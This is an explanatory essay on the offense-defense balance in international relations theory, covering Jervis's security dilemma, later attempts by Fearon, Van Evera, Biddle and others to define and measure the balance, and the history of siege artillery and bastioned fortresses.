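# How new weapons and dual-use technologies have shifted the balance between attack and defense, and what this implies for AI

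## What it means for a technology to favor attack or defense

In 1932, governments at a general disarmament conference in Geneva considered a proposal to abolish weapons that served mainly for attack. The American ambassador, Hugh Gibson, asked at the outset for special restrictions on tanks and heavy mobile guns, which his delegation regarded as primarily offensive, according to an account in the online library ibiblio. But delegates disagreed about which tanks were offensive. In a telegram that reached Washington on 31 May, Gibson reported that the British wanted to class every armed and armored vehicle above 25 tons as offensive. The French would class only tanks of about 70 tons that way, because nothing lighter could attack permanent fortifications. Gibson added that this did not fit what the Americans knew of the French position, which was that medium tanks might be offensive but very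 heavy ones could only be defensive, since they could not travel far.

In his telegram, Gibson attributed much of the disagreement to politics. The countries defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish whatever the peace treaties had denied them, and Poland and Bulgaria feared losing their means of defense against the Soviet Union. On 7 June, the land committee admitted that it could not agree on how offensive any single land weapon was (Auckland Star, *Land Armaments*, 1932). Britain still tried to draw a distinction, and by July it was advocating the abolition of all tanks above 20 tons (Hansard, 1932). The British delegation said that lighter tanks were "markedly less offensive" and that armies needed them to save manpower and to police the colonies (Papers Past).

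Scholars of international relations define the offense-defense balance as the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend against that attack, given the technology and geography of the time. A technology favors offense if it makes attack take fewer resources relative to defense, and favors defense if it does the reverse. Many of the hard cases involve dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful uses, or both defensive and offensive ones. For example, a railway can carry grain or troops, and a tank can lead an invasion or stop one. Artificial intelligence is dual-use in both senses, and people now ask whether it favors attack or defense, as the delegates in Geneva asked about tanks.

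### Why easy conquest makes states dangerous to each other

The standard account of why the balance matters comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). It begins with the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. A government may be content with what it has, but it cannot bind its successors, and its neighbors know that. So each state arms, which creates the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

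Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance, which he divided into a question about money and a question about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough, a state that adds $100 million of arms prompts its neighbor to add $50 million, the state responds with $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses are $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and they keep growing. These figures are illustrative, but Jervis described the mechanism. Arms races therefore tend to end when defense is cheaper than attack, provided neither side wants an unreasonable amount of security.

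The timing question is whether it is better, with the forces already on hand, to attack or to wait. When attacking is better, each government in a crisis has a first-strike incentive, meaning that it gains by moving first, and it knows that the other side does too. Even a government that wants only to keep its own territory may then start the war. Jervis contrasts the armies and navies of 1914. Generals on both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization, so the armies rushed to attack. The navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in harbor, so each prepared to defend itself.

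Expectations of easy conquest also do damage more gradually. Leaders who expect the winner of a war to win quickly and with few losses see more to gain from fighting. They cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming before they arm too, because they expect the war to be over before their own factories could catch up. They recruit allies in peacetime, which divides the continent into fixed camps, and they become quicker to interpret ambiguous behavior as hostile.

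All of this depends on what leaders believe, and in 1914 they wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that if governments had known this, they would have sent their troops to their own trenches first. The case fits the theory well but may be a poor test of it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) complained that the First World War had served as both the main source of these hypotheses and their main test, and he found mixed support for them in a longer historical record.

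Jervis also considered whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming others, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. Combining this variable with the offense-defense balance gives four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Arms races are likely and crises turn into wars; Europe before 1914 came close | The dilemma persists in a milder form; most periods of history |
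| **Observers can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

Jervis put pre-1914 Europe near the top left of this scheme because of what its leaders believed, but held that it would have belonged at the bottom right had they understood their own weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the article that, for most of the period between 1871 and 1914, nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces in Europe. His claim about the strength of the defense does not depend on reconciling the two.

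The Geneva talks failed over whether observers can ever tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the negotiations, thought a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that practical people could still recognize the clear cases on either side, even without a precise dividing line. Jervis mostly sided with Simon. Forts and fixed guns, for example, cannot occupy another country. He also argued that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but Germany needed them even against a France without tanks, because it had no other way through the French lines. The test is which side would still want the weapon if the other gave it up, and it works even for a weapon that both sides can use.

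Civilian uses make it even harder to infer a state's intentions from what it builds. Governments of the period were more alarmed by a railway with no commercial value than by a profitable one, since only an army could want it. In a 1903 memorandum on a possible railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border, British planners judged that a British line would bring a defensive advantage and a Russian line to the same place an offensive one. If both countries built lines, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. Jervis noted that the planners never considered neither side building.

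### One phrase with several meanings

Jervis used "advantage" in more than one sense, and he was not alone. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), went through the literature, along with eight centuries of judgments about who had the advantage when, and found writers using the phrase for different things:

- the ease of conquest, meaning how readily an army can take territory;
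- the characteristics of weapons, such as mobility, that suit them to attack;
- the relative spending that attack and defense require;
- the ratio of attacking to defending forces that an attacker needs in order to win;
- the first-strike incentive.

The ease-of-conquest and first-strike definitions can contradict each other, so two historians could agree on the facts of a case and still classify it differently. Suppose two neighboring states have fortified borders that neither army can cross, but both keep their bombers on open airfields. Conquest is nearly impossible, which gives defense the advantage under the ease-of-conquest definition. But whichever air force strikes first can destroy the other on the ground, so the first-strike definition favors offense. The Western Front in September 1939 was a little like this. Both armies went straight to defensive positions, and Jervis found an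 incentive to strike first only in the air, where the forces were too weak to do what people had hoped and feared.

### The balance as a ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) wrote *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* to answer critics who said that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces, so a higher ratio favors defense.

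Suppose a defender has spent 100 and an attacker would have to spend 300 to break through, so the attacker-to-defender cost ratio is 3. If a new weapon lets the attacker break through for 150, the ratio falls to 1.5. This is a large shift toward offense, since attack now costs half as much, but defense keeps the advantage because the attacker must still spend 50% more than the defender.

Neither fact alone shows whether the defender is safe. Against a rival with 120 to spend, it was safe before the new weapon and still is. A rival with 200 could not have broken through before but now can. To keep that rival out, the defender must raise its own spending above 133, assuming an attacker still needs to spend 1.5 times as much as the defender as the forces grow. Richer states can conquer poorer ones even when defense has the advantage, and a new weapon can decide which states survive even if defense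 keeps that advantage.

Shifts are also safer to assert than levels. To claim that the ratio is 3, an analyst needs to know what a successful attack would cost, which depends on terrain, training, how much territory the attacker wants and many other things that nobody observes until war comes. Most of these unknowns affect the cost both before and after the new weapon, so they largely cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the estimate of 300 was badly wrong and the true figure was 180. Halving it gives 90, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 0.9. An analyst who relied on the estimate would be right that the weapon had moved the balance toward offense but wrong that defense still had the advantage.

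Fearon's definition also emphasizes change. Let A be what a state can expect to gain from attacking a rival, and D what it can expect if the rival attacks and it defends. A change in technology or geography that raises A − D moves the balance toward offense, and the absolute sizes of A and D hardly matter. A wider stretch of water between two countries, for example, lowers A − D and moves the balance toward defense.

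Still, analysts can get the direction of a shift wrong. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that cheap guided missiles had given the advantage back to the defense. Prices seemed to support this, since one tank cost half a million dollars, enough to buy 25 missiles at $20,000 each. But Jervis, writing a few years later, reported that closer study had cast doubt on the conclusion and left no firm judgment either way. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio compares whole forces, so it can't be calculated from the prices of a single missile and a single tank.

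### Distinctions that change the answer

An advantage for the defender in a battle can hurt the country that is defending itself in the war. In a single engagement (the tactical level), most physical factors help the defender, who fires from cover while the attacker crosses open ground. But in the war as a whole (the strategic level), the side firing from cover may be the invader. Germany seized part of France in 1914 and dug in, and the strength of the defense then made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. Forts can also help an aggressor. Jervis cites a remark that Churchill attributed to the German foreign minister in 1936, that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would rethink their foreign policies.

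People also confuse the offense-defense balance with the balance of power, which is the relative strength of two particular sides. Fearon again uses the tank as his example. The usual view is that tanks favored offense in the 1930s, though hardly anyone outside Germany noticed, but that defense had the advantage, even leaving nuclear weapons aside, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other with thousands of tanks in the 1970s and 1980s. Fearon argued that if tanks favor defense once both sides use them well, they may have favored defense in the 1930s too, and Germany had a lead in using them. To check this, he proposed asking whether the Germans would have done just as well, or better, had they been the ones under attack. If so, tanks had made Germany stronger without making attack easier relative to defense.

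The first user's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a technology favors attack or defense. Fearon distinguished a weapon's effect under the doctrines armies actually have from its effect once every side has found its best response. Glaser and Kaufmann wanted to define the balance only by best responses. Fearon thought the choice should depend on the purpose, since predicting what governments will do requires knowing how they actually deploy their forces. The distinction matters most in the years just after an innovation, when one side has learned to use it and the other has not.

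Finally, every definition so far has been about territory. Jervis called keeping the other side out the essence of defense, and when attackers had to send armies, this also protected the population. With weapons that kill at a distance, an army can hold the whole border while the people behind it die, so a "defensive advantage" in the territorial sense no longer protects them. Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for the defense, although he accepted that no defense against nuclear weapons was possible.

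He also observed that states can be patient because they are harder to destroy than individual people are. A country that can survive a surprise attack has time and room for error, so it need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Weapons of mass killing reduce both. The cost ratio for these weapons has to measure what an attacker must spend to cause deaths on a given scale, divided by what the defender has spent on preventing them. A ratio of 3 is much less reassuring when an attacker can try several times and one success destroys a city than it is at a border, where an army can retake a lost province.

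## How scholars have measured the balance, and why they disagree

Historians often describe a whole era as favoring attack or defense, usually without calculating a cost ratio first. In his 1984 survey, Levy compared their verdicts on the years since 1200. Writers agreed that defense was superior until about 1450 and offense from then until about 1525. They disagreed about the next 125 years. They agreed that defense was superior again from 1650 to 1740, but some extended this period to the French Revolution, while others thought Frederick the Great's mobile tactics had ended it before then.

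Levy then counted the years from 1495 to 1945 on which historians agreed. They agreed that the offense was superior in 55 of those years and that the defense was superior in at most 130. At least 265 years, almost 60% of the total, had no clear classification.

Some of those years are uncertain because historians disagree about them. In others, such as the years before 1914, leaders at the time believed the opposite of what historians later concluded. Anyone testing whether the balance causes war therefore has to make contestable judgments about more than half of the record.

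### Does easy conquest make war more common?

If Jervis was right, wars should be more frequent when attack is easier. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, tested this on Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789. He gave ten reasons to expect the effect, one of which is that easier conquest makes striking first more rewarding. Suppose a state that is outnumbered two to one reverses the ratio with a surprise strike. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage to conquer, the strike changes little, since neither side can conquer the other before or after it. But if they need only 1.5 to one, the state goes from being open to conquest to being able to conquer its rival.

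Van Evera used histories to estimate whether each period favored aggressors or defenders, based on military technology and doctrine, geography, social order and diplomacy. He included diplomacy because an attacker may also have to defeat its victim's allies. He also estimated which side leaders at the time believed had the advantage. By "offense dominant" he meant only that conquest was easier than usual, because he thought conquest was almost never easier than defense. His main estimates for Europe are below, with "neither" for his middle category.

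| Period | Military factors favored | Diplomacy favored | Overall balance favored | Leaders believed it favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Neither | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
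| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–1945 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The amount of war matches leaders' beliefs about the balance in every period except 1856–1871, when they thought conquest was easy but there was only a medium amount of war. It matches the actual balance less well, mainly because of 1890–1918. Van Evera concluded that war in Europe had followed the balance loosely and beliefs about it very closely, and that all three of his cases supported the theory. He considered the European test strong because no other theory claimed to explain the whole pattern.

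But Van Evera's test covers only eight periods, and he made the estimates himself, knowing how much war each period had seen. Fearon had also criticized an earlier version of the test, in Van Evera's dissertation, for relying on diplomacy. Finding that war is rarer when states practice defensive diplomacy is close to finding that war is rarer when states try to avoid it. Alliances may also be a response to the military balance. If governments ally against aggressors because they think attack is easy, an offensive advantage may have helped keep the peace, and a measure of the balance that includes alliances will hide this.

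Diplomacy matters less to the published result than this criticism suggests. In the table, military factors alone match the amount of war in six of the eight periods, the same number as the overall balance. It is harder to tell whether Van Evera classified the military factors correctly, especially for the decades after Napoleon. He classified 1816–1856 as favoring defenders partly because governments had given up their mass armies. Fearon argued that small armies would give offense a very large advantage if governments still knew how to raise mass armies.

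The 1930s pose another problem for the theory, which normally associates a belief in strong defense with peace. Van Evera thought that Hitler exaggerated the strength of offense while Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated it. These three countries therefore found German expansion less frightening and did less to oppose it, which made conquest easier.

### Judging the balance by how wars end

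Fearon doubted that anyone could work out the balance for a whole era from its weapons. An analyst would have to classify each innovation, weigh it against all the others, and combine the results for states in very different positions. In the nineteenth century, for example, armies became far more mobile while rifles became far deadlier, and there is no obvious way to combine the two effects.

He proposed judging the balance by how wars turned out instead. If wars between roughly equal opponents are long and indecisive, defense is strong, and if they are short and decisive, offense is strong. By this measure, defense was stronger in 1648–1789 than in 1815–1913. In the earlier period, the median war involving a great power lasted four years, and armies spent much of their time on sieges. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could hope for was "some small city on the frontier" or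 land that would not repay the cost of taking it. In the later period, the median was less than ten months, and a few battles often decided a war.

The theory implies that the later period should have had more wars, but it had fewer. Using Levy's data on great-power conflict, Fearon counted 32 wars involving a great power in 1648–1789, or 0.22 a year, and 18 in 1815–1913, or 0.18 a year. Wars with great powers on both sides fell from 20 to 4, or from 0.14 a year to 0.04. The earlier wars were also bloodier, averaging 152,000 great-power battle deaths, compared with about 39,000 later. Van Evera's European test begins in 1789, so it leaves out most of the period that counts against the theory.

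Fearon suggested that a stronger offense can also discourage war, because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. When defense is strong, a ruler can fight over a border province with little risk of losing the capital. Once mass armies could cross Europe quickly, losing one or two battles could bring an enemy army to the capital.

He illustrated this with a state that values a share x of its region at √x, so it cares more about avoiding elimination than about gaining extra territory. If war is equally likely to bring total victory or total defeat, its expected value to the state is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A peaceful settlement that gives the state a quarter of the region is worth the same, since √0.25 = 0.5. If its rival has the same preferences, both will accept any division that gives each side at least 25%.

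Now suppose that a stalemate, which leaves each side with half the region, is as likely as victory or defeat. War is then less dangerous, so its expected value rises to (1 + 0 + 0.71) / 3 = 0.57, and each state needs about 32% of the region to prefer peace. The range of settlements acceptable to both narrows from 25–75% to 32–68%, so negotiations are more likely to fail.

Other effects make war more likely. Faster transport also increases the gain from striking first, and decisive wars may be less destructive than stalemates. So Fearon's argument shows only that a stronger offense could make war either more or less likely overall.

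Fearon's evidence that rulers had more to fear from war after Napoleon is fairly strong. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cited a study covering 1815–1975, which found that 18.8% of states that fought had a violent change of regime during the war or within three years. The rate was 29.5% for losers, and 44% for states that lost wars they had started. Rulers also seem to have chosen their wars more carefully. Major powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 but 73.6% in the nineteenth century.

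Separating the effect of technology from that of politics is harder. Fearon thought that the French Revolution had also forced rulers to justify war to their people, which gave them another reason for caution. He acknowledged a further problem with his measure. An innovation that makes battles more decisive without helping attackers more than defenders shortens wars but leaves the balance unchanged. Some of the shift he attributed to offense may instead reflect more decisive battles.

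Van Evera accepted Fearon's logic but replied that very few policymakers had cited the strength of offense as a reason for caution. The two also counted different wars. Van Evera looked at major European wars and found that Prussia and Germany, which had the least defensible borders, had started the most. Fearon used totals since 1815 that included colonial and other wars outside Europe. By that count, France had fought 22 wars, Britain and Russia 19 each, and Germany fewer than half as many as any of them. Fearon explained Britain's total by arguing that the English Channel let it fight on the edges of its empire without risking London.

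Geography gave the theory some of its best support. Distance makes attack harder, and Fearon reported that 59 of 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbors or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about. He also counted the peace among major powers since 1945 as partial support for the theory, although wars between them had been growing rarer since 1495, long before nuclear weapons.

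### Statistical tests and single technologies

Later studies tested the theory with statistical models. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, modeled how the numbers of wars and lesser military disputes in the international system changed as the balance shifted. Their results cast doubt on the claims that the balance has an important effect on conflict and that it explains conflict better than rival theories do.

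This is a problem for anyone who treats the balance as the main explanation of war and peace across an era. It matters less to Glaser and Kaufmann, who define the balance for a particular pair of states. A weapon might make France easier for Germany to invade while leaving Britain as safe as before, and a single figure for all of Europe would not show the difference.

Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, used data on wars from 1817 to 1992 to test offense–defense theory's predictions about how long wars last. The data did not support them. This result also raises doubts about Fearon's method, which infers the strength of offense largely from how quickly wars end.

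The political scientist Keir Lieber looked at individual technologies in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) and *War and the Engineers* (2005). Theorists often assume that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber examined two innovations in mobility (railroads and tanks) and two in firepower (the small arms and artillery of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and nuclear weapons).

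Railroads did not fit the rule, because defenders could move reserves along their own lines while invaders had trouble using trains beyond the border. Fearon similarly noted that a retreating army can destroy the track behind it. Improved rifles and artillery made it harder to attack prepared positions, but Lieber found less consistent effects on whole campaigns and wars. Lieber did not think tanks had moved the balance toward offense, because they were useful for counterattacks as well as invasions.

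Nuclear weapons fit the rule best, since they made it nearly impossible for one great power to conquer another. But the theory also implies that states this secure should compete less, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely for decades. Lieber concluded that political aims explained states' behavior better than the balance did. Van Evera argued that the two kept competing because their governments were slow to understand how safe they were. He may be right, but without separate evidence of what leaders thought, almost any case that contradicts the theory can be explained away as the result of mistaken beliefs.

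Despite these results, the idea of a balance still influences policy debates. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) gives the examples of crisis instability in East Asia and the possible advantages of moving first with cyber weapons.

### Weapons and how armies use them

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that both sides in this debate had paid too much attention to weapons. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) and his book *Military Power* (2004), he emphasized force employment, meaning how armies use their troops and weapons. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, distinguishes two kinds of technological explanation that he rejected. One is that the weapons of a period favor attack or defense for everyone, and the other is that the side with better weapons wins whether it attacks or defends.

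His explanation starts from the growth of firepower since about 1900. Troops who cross open ground in a group die quickly, and better weapons kill them even faster. But troops who spread out, use cover, move in small units and coordinate with artillery present far fewer targets. If defenders put most of their troops in the front line, an attacker who breaks through has little left to fight. If they arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves, they can give up some ground, slow the attack and then strike back. The harm a new weapon does therefore depends heavily on how skilled the opponent is at these tactics.

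Biddle tested this with case studies, statistics on twentieth-century wars and battles, and computer simulation. He chose cases in which weapons or numbers would predict one result and force employment would predict another. In March 1918, after more than three years of near-stalemate on the Western Front, a German offensive advanced up to 40 miles. The weapons had hardly changed, but the Germans attacked in small, well-coordinated groups, and the British had too many troops near the front. In July 1944, a British offensive in Normandy had three armored divisions and command of the air, which should have favored a breakthrough. It gained only about seven miles, because the tanks advanced with too little infantry support against defenses arranged in depth.

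The 1991 Gulf War was a harder case, because technology seemed to explain the outcome. The American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 while defeating a large Iraqi army. Biddle simulated one of the tank battles with Iraqi mistakes corrected, such as poorly prepared positions and outposts that failed to give warning. American losses in the simulation rose sharply, even though the weapons were the same. He concluded that the coalition's technology had been so effective because the Iraqis had left themselves exposed to it.

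These cases show that force employment can reverse an outcome that the weapons seem to predict. Biddle chose them for their contrast, so only the statistics can show how often this happens. Kugler (2005), reviewing *Military Power*, summarized it as claiming that force employment matters as much as troop numbers and weapon sophistication, which would mean that weapons still matter a great deal.

Defenders of offense-defense theory can accept much of this. Glaser and Kaufmann propose measuring the offense-defense balance on the assumption that both sides make the best possible use of their forces. By that definition, the German advance of 1918 is evidence about the balance only if a well-organized British defense would also have failed. Otherwise the advance reflects a difference in skill, which is part of the balance of power instead.

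Fearon used similar reasoning against Jonathan Shimshoni, who had argued that creative commanders can nearly always find a way to attack successfully. Fearon replied that defenders can be creative too.

Armies often fail to use new weapons well, so a balance defined by the best use of weapons may describe a war that nobody has fought. An analyst then has to estimate it from exercises, simulations and judgment. Biddle's approach handles this problem better because it accounts for what armies can actually do. But a forecaster would need to know how each side will train and organize, which is often harder to find out than what equipment it has bought.

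A technology may also have more than one best use. Fearon pointed out that with some technologies, a state's best reply may be to match its rival's deployment, whether offensive or defensive. The technology alone then does not determine the balance. States could end up all deploying offensively or all deploying defensively, and an arms control agreement might help them choose the safer outcome.

### When a stronger offense leaves states better off

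Most scholars have assumed that states become worse off as attack becomes easier. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is true only up to a point. In their model, two identical states repeatedly decide how much of their resources to spend on arms and whether to attack. Arms are useful only for winning or deterring a war. The winner of a war takes over the loser's resources and never has to arm again, and the loser ceases to exist.

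In one model, an attacker with arms A beats a defender with arms D with probability mA / (mA + D), where m measures the advantage of offense. If m is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, which is like a cost ratio of 3. If m is 1, equally armed sides have equal chances. If m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

When m is very low, small armies are enough to deter an attack, and both states can spend most of their resources on other things. As m rises, each must spend more on arms to deter the other, until no amount is enough and war becomes the only outcome. Up to this point, the model agrees with Jervis.

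The model departs from him once m, which measures the attacker's advantage, is above 1. The result of a war then depends more on who attacks and less on who has more arms. If an attacker starts with equal arms and doubles them, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% when m is 1, but only from 90% to 95% when m is 9. States therefore spend less on arms as m rises. In a version of the model that divides a war into a series of operations, wars also end sooner and cost less. The two states' combined welfare is highest when defense is very strong, lowest when the balance is intermediate, and in between when offense is very strong. Nilsson likewise concluded that arms races and fear of attack should be less severe under a strong offense than theorists had assumed.

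Bressler and colleagues cite Nazi Germany as an example of an expensive peace. Its military spending rose from 1% of national output in 1933 to 20% in 1938. Their examples of recovery include China, where the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years and ended more than two centuries of war, and Japan, where new weapons and military organization helped end a long civil war around 1600.

The recovery depends on several assumptions. States must care enough about the present to hold back some resources from war. If they care only about the distant future, they spend everything on arms once war is unavoidable, and a stronger offense brings no savings. Conquest must also end the rivalry for good, and a certain victory must be better than peace. If war is so destructive that it isn't, no state in the model attacks, however high m is. According to the paper, nuclear weapons could have this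 effect, provided both sides can retaliate.

The paper also warns against treating this result as an argument for conquest. A strong defense is still best for both states, and uniting by agreement would end the rivalry without a war. Governments have often overestimated how easy attack would be. The paper's examples include Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, which leaders expected to win quickly but which led to years of war. A government that attacks because it thinks m is high may find that m is close to 1, where wars are most expensive in the model.

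## Fortresses and siege guns: protection against penetration

Whole eras are hard to classify, but the contest between walls and guns in Europe is easier to follow. Around 1400, a good stone wall could keep an army out for months. By 1450, heavy guns could break one in days. By the 1520s, engineers had developed a fortress that could hold out for months again.

### Why stone walls held

A medieval army could get into a walled town by climbing the wall, finding someone inside to open a gate, or waiting until the food ran out. Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, explains that castle builders worried more about these threats than about attackers knocking the wall down, so they used their limited stone to build walls that were high but thin. In 1304, a giant catapult called Warwolf broke through the walls of Stirling Castle with stones of nearly 300 pounds. But most catapults only damaged towers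 and battlements, and builders responded by making walls about half a meter thicker.

Waiting was difficult too, because the besiegers had to feed themselves, often from countryside they had already stripped. Soldiers who served in return for land commonly owed only about forty days a year, so a commander who wanted to keep them longer had to pay them. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) reports that most cities that fell in this period fell to internal revolts rather than foreign armies.

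The first cannon made little difference to sieges. At Berwick in 1333, English guns knocked down houses and churches inside the town, but the siege went on until the defenders ran short of food. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, suggests that guns spread at first because they were cheap and frighteningly loud. In 1353, a small gun cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald, a mechanical weapon that shot large bolts. Defenders used guns too, and as late as about 1420, a German writer thought that a well-equipped castle with good gunners could hold off any enemy until help arrived.

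### How guns broke the walls

Rouen held out for nearly six months in 1418–19 despite heavy bombardment, and Cherbourg and Meaux lasted seven months each. Chroniclers said all three towns surrendered because they had run out of supplies. From about 1423, chroniclers began to describe garrisons surrendering because guns had wrecked their defenses. Harfleur resisted the English for more than three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French after a 17-day bombardment in 1449. At Blaye, in 1451, the walls came down in five days. According to Rogers, the English had relatively weak artillery in 1440, so the two sieges of Harfleur exaggerate the change.

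Rogers thought longer barrels were probably the most important improvement. In 1400, the barrel of a large gun was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball's diameter, but by 1430 it was at least three times the diameter. The expanding gas pushed the ball for longer, so the ball left the gun faster. A ball's energy increases with the square of its speed, so a ball traveling 40% faster carries almost twice the energy. Longer barrels were also more accurate, which let gunners hit the same part of a wall repeatedly.

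Longer barrels also made guns quicker to load, because crews no longer had to seal the ball in place with wet mud and straw and wait for it to dry. One gunner who managed three shots in a day with an older gun, each at a different target, had to make a pilgrimage to Rome because people thought the devil had helped him.

Siege methods had changed much less. French engineers in 1450 dug covered trenches and protected their guns with earth, but an account of Henry V's siege of Harfleur in 1415 describes much the same techniques. Biddle argued that force employment is important in modern war, but in this earlier case the weapon itself explains more of the change.

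Two campaigns made the new guns famous. In 1453, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II fired some 5,000 shots at Constantinople, whose inner wall was up to six meters thick. Mangini and Petroff credit the guns with making his victory possible, although Devereaux points out that the walls withstood them in many places. The Ottomans also greatly outnumbered the defenders, so the guns were only part of the reason the city fell.

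In 1494, Charles VIII of France invaded Italy with guns on wheeled carriages, which his army could move and aim much more easily than earlier guns. He reached the fortress of Mordano on 19 October. By the next day, his guns had breached the walls and his troops had sacked it and massacred the inhabitants. Florence surrendered promptly, and Naples followed in 1495. The Italian historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that these guns did as much in hours as earlier ones had done in days.

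Historians have quoted Guicciardini's account so often that it carries great authority, but fear may have mattered as much as the guns. After Mordano, towns had good reason to surrender even if their walls were strong. The conquest also did not last. Other powers formed a league against Charles in 1495, and France made no permanent gains in the Italian wars that followed.

European walls were also unusually vulnerable. Many Chinese cities had thick walls with a core of packed earth, which could absorb a cannonball without shattering, so the same guns would have achieved much less there. The size of the shift toward offense therefore depended on what defenders had already built.

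### The bastioned fortress

Italian engineers first adapted old walls, sometimes by piling earth behind them, and then developed a new design that many historians call the *trace italienne*. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, admits that he introduced the term in 1972, wrongly believing that people had used it when the fortresses were built. He dates guns that could smash walls to the 1430s and fortresses that could resist them to the 1520s, a lag of about ninety years. In Italy, the lag was closer to thirty years, counting from Charles's invasion.

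The new wall was a thick bank of earth with a brick or stone face. Earth shifts when a cannonball hits it, but it does not shatter. It also can't hold a steep slope, so the walls had to be lower and slope backward, which made them easier to climb. The engineers used firepower to stop attackers from climbing them.

Each corner had a bastion, a pointed platform that projected from the wall. Cannon on its two outer sides fired at distant besiegers. Soldiers on its two shorter sides, where it joined the wall, could fire along the foot of the wall toward the next bastion. Anyone who brought a ladder to the wall came under fire from the bastions at both ends. The angled sides also made many cannonballs glance off.

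A wide ditch made the wall harder to climb and shielded its base from artillery. Beyond the ditch, a gentle slope called the glacis exposed approaching troops to fire. Many fortresses also had ravelins, triangular outworks in front of the main wall. Ravelins had no wall at the back, so attackers who captured one had no cover from defenders on the main wall.

### How to take one

A besieging army had to dig its way toward such a fortress, because the defenders' cannon would destroy any guns lined up in front of it. The attackers built one ring of earthworks to shut the garrison in and another to keep a relief army out. They then dug a trench parallel to the defenses, roughly out of range, and worked forward from it, mostly at night, to a second parallel and a third. From the third parallel, on the glacis, their guns could breach the main wall.

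Both sides could estimate how long a siege would take. At several stages, the attackers offered the garrison generous terms, usually including the right to march home. They wanted to avoid the cost of a longer siege and the heavy losses of an assault. The garrison knew that soldiers who had to storm a town would probably loot it and kill many of its people.

The table compares some siege lengths given by Rogers, Devereaux, and Welsh, in *The cruel siege of Siena*.

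| Defenses and guns | Siege | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Old walls, weaker guns | Rouen, 1418–19 | Nearly 6 months |
| | Meaux, 1421 | 7 months |
| | Guise, 1424–25 | About 13 months |
| Old walls, heavy guns | Harfleur, 1449 | 17 days |
| | Blaye, 1451 | 5 days |
| | Mordano, 1494 | 1 day |
| Newer fortifications, heavy guns | Siena, 1554–55 | More than 1 year |
| | Breda, from 1624 | 9 months |
| | Ostend, from 1601 | 3 years |

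These are well-known sieges, not a random sample, but the differences are large. Devereaux, drawing on Parker's work, describes Breda as a fairly short siege for its time and Ostend as a fairly long one.

In the late seventeenth century, Louis XIV's engineer Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban made sieges faster and more systematic. His use of trenches parallel to the walls at Maastricht in 1673 helped the French take the city in about two weeks. He also developed ricochet fire, in which gunners used a smaller charge so that the ball bounced along the top of a rampart and hit the guns and crews behind it.

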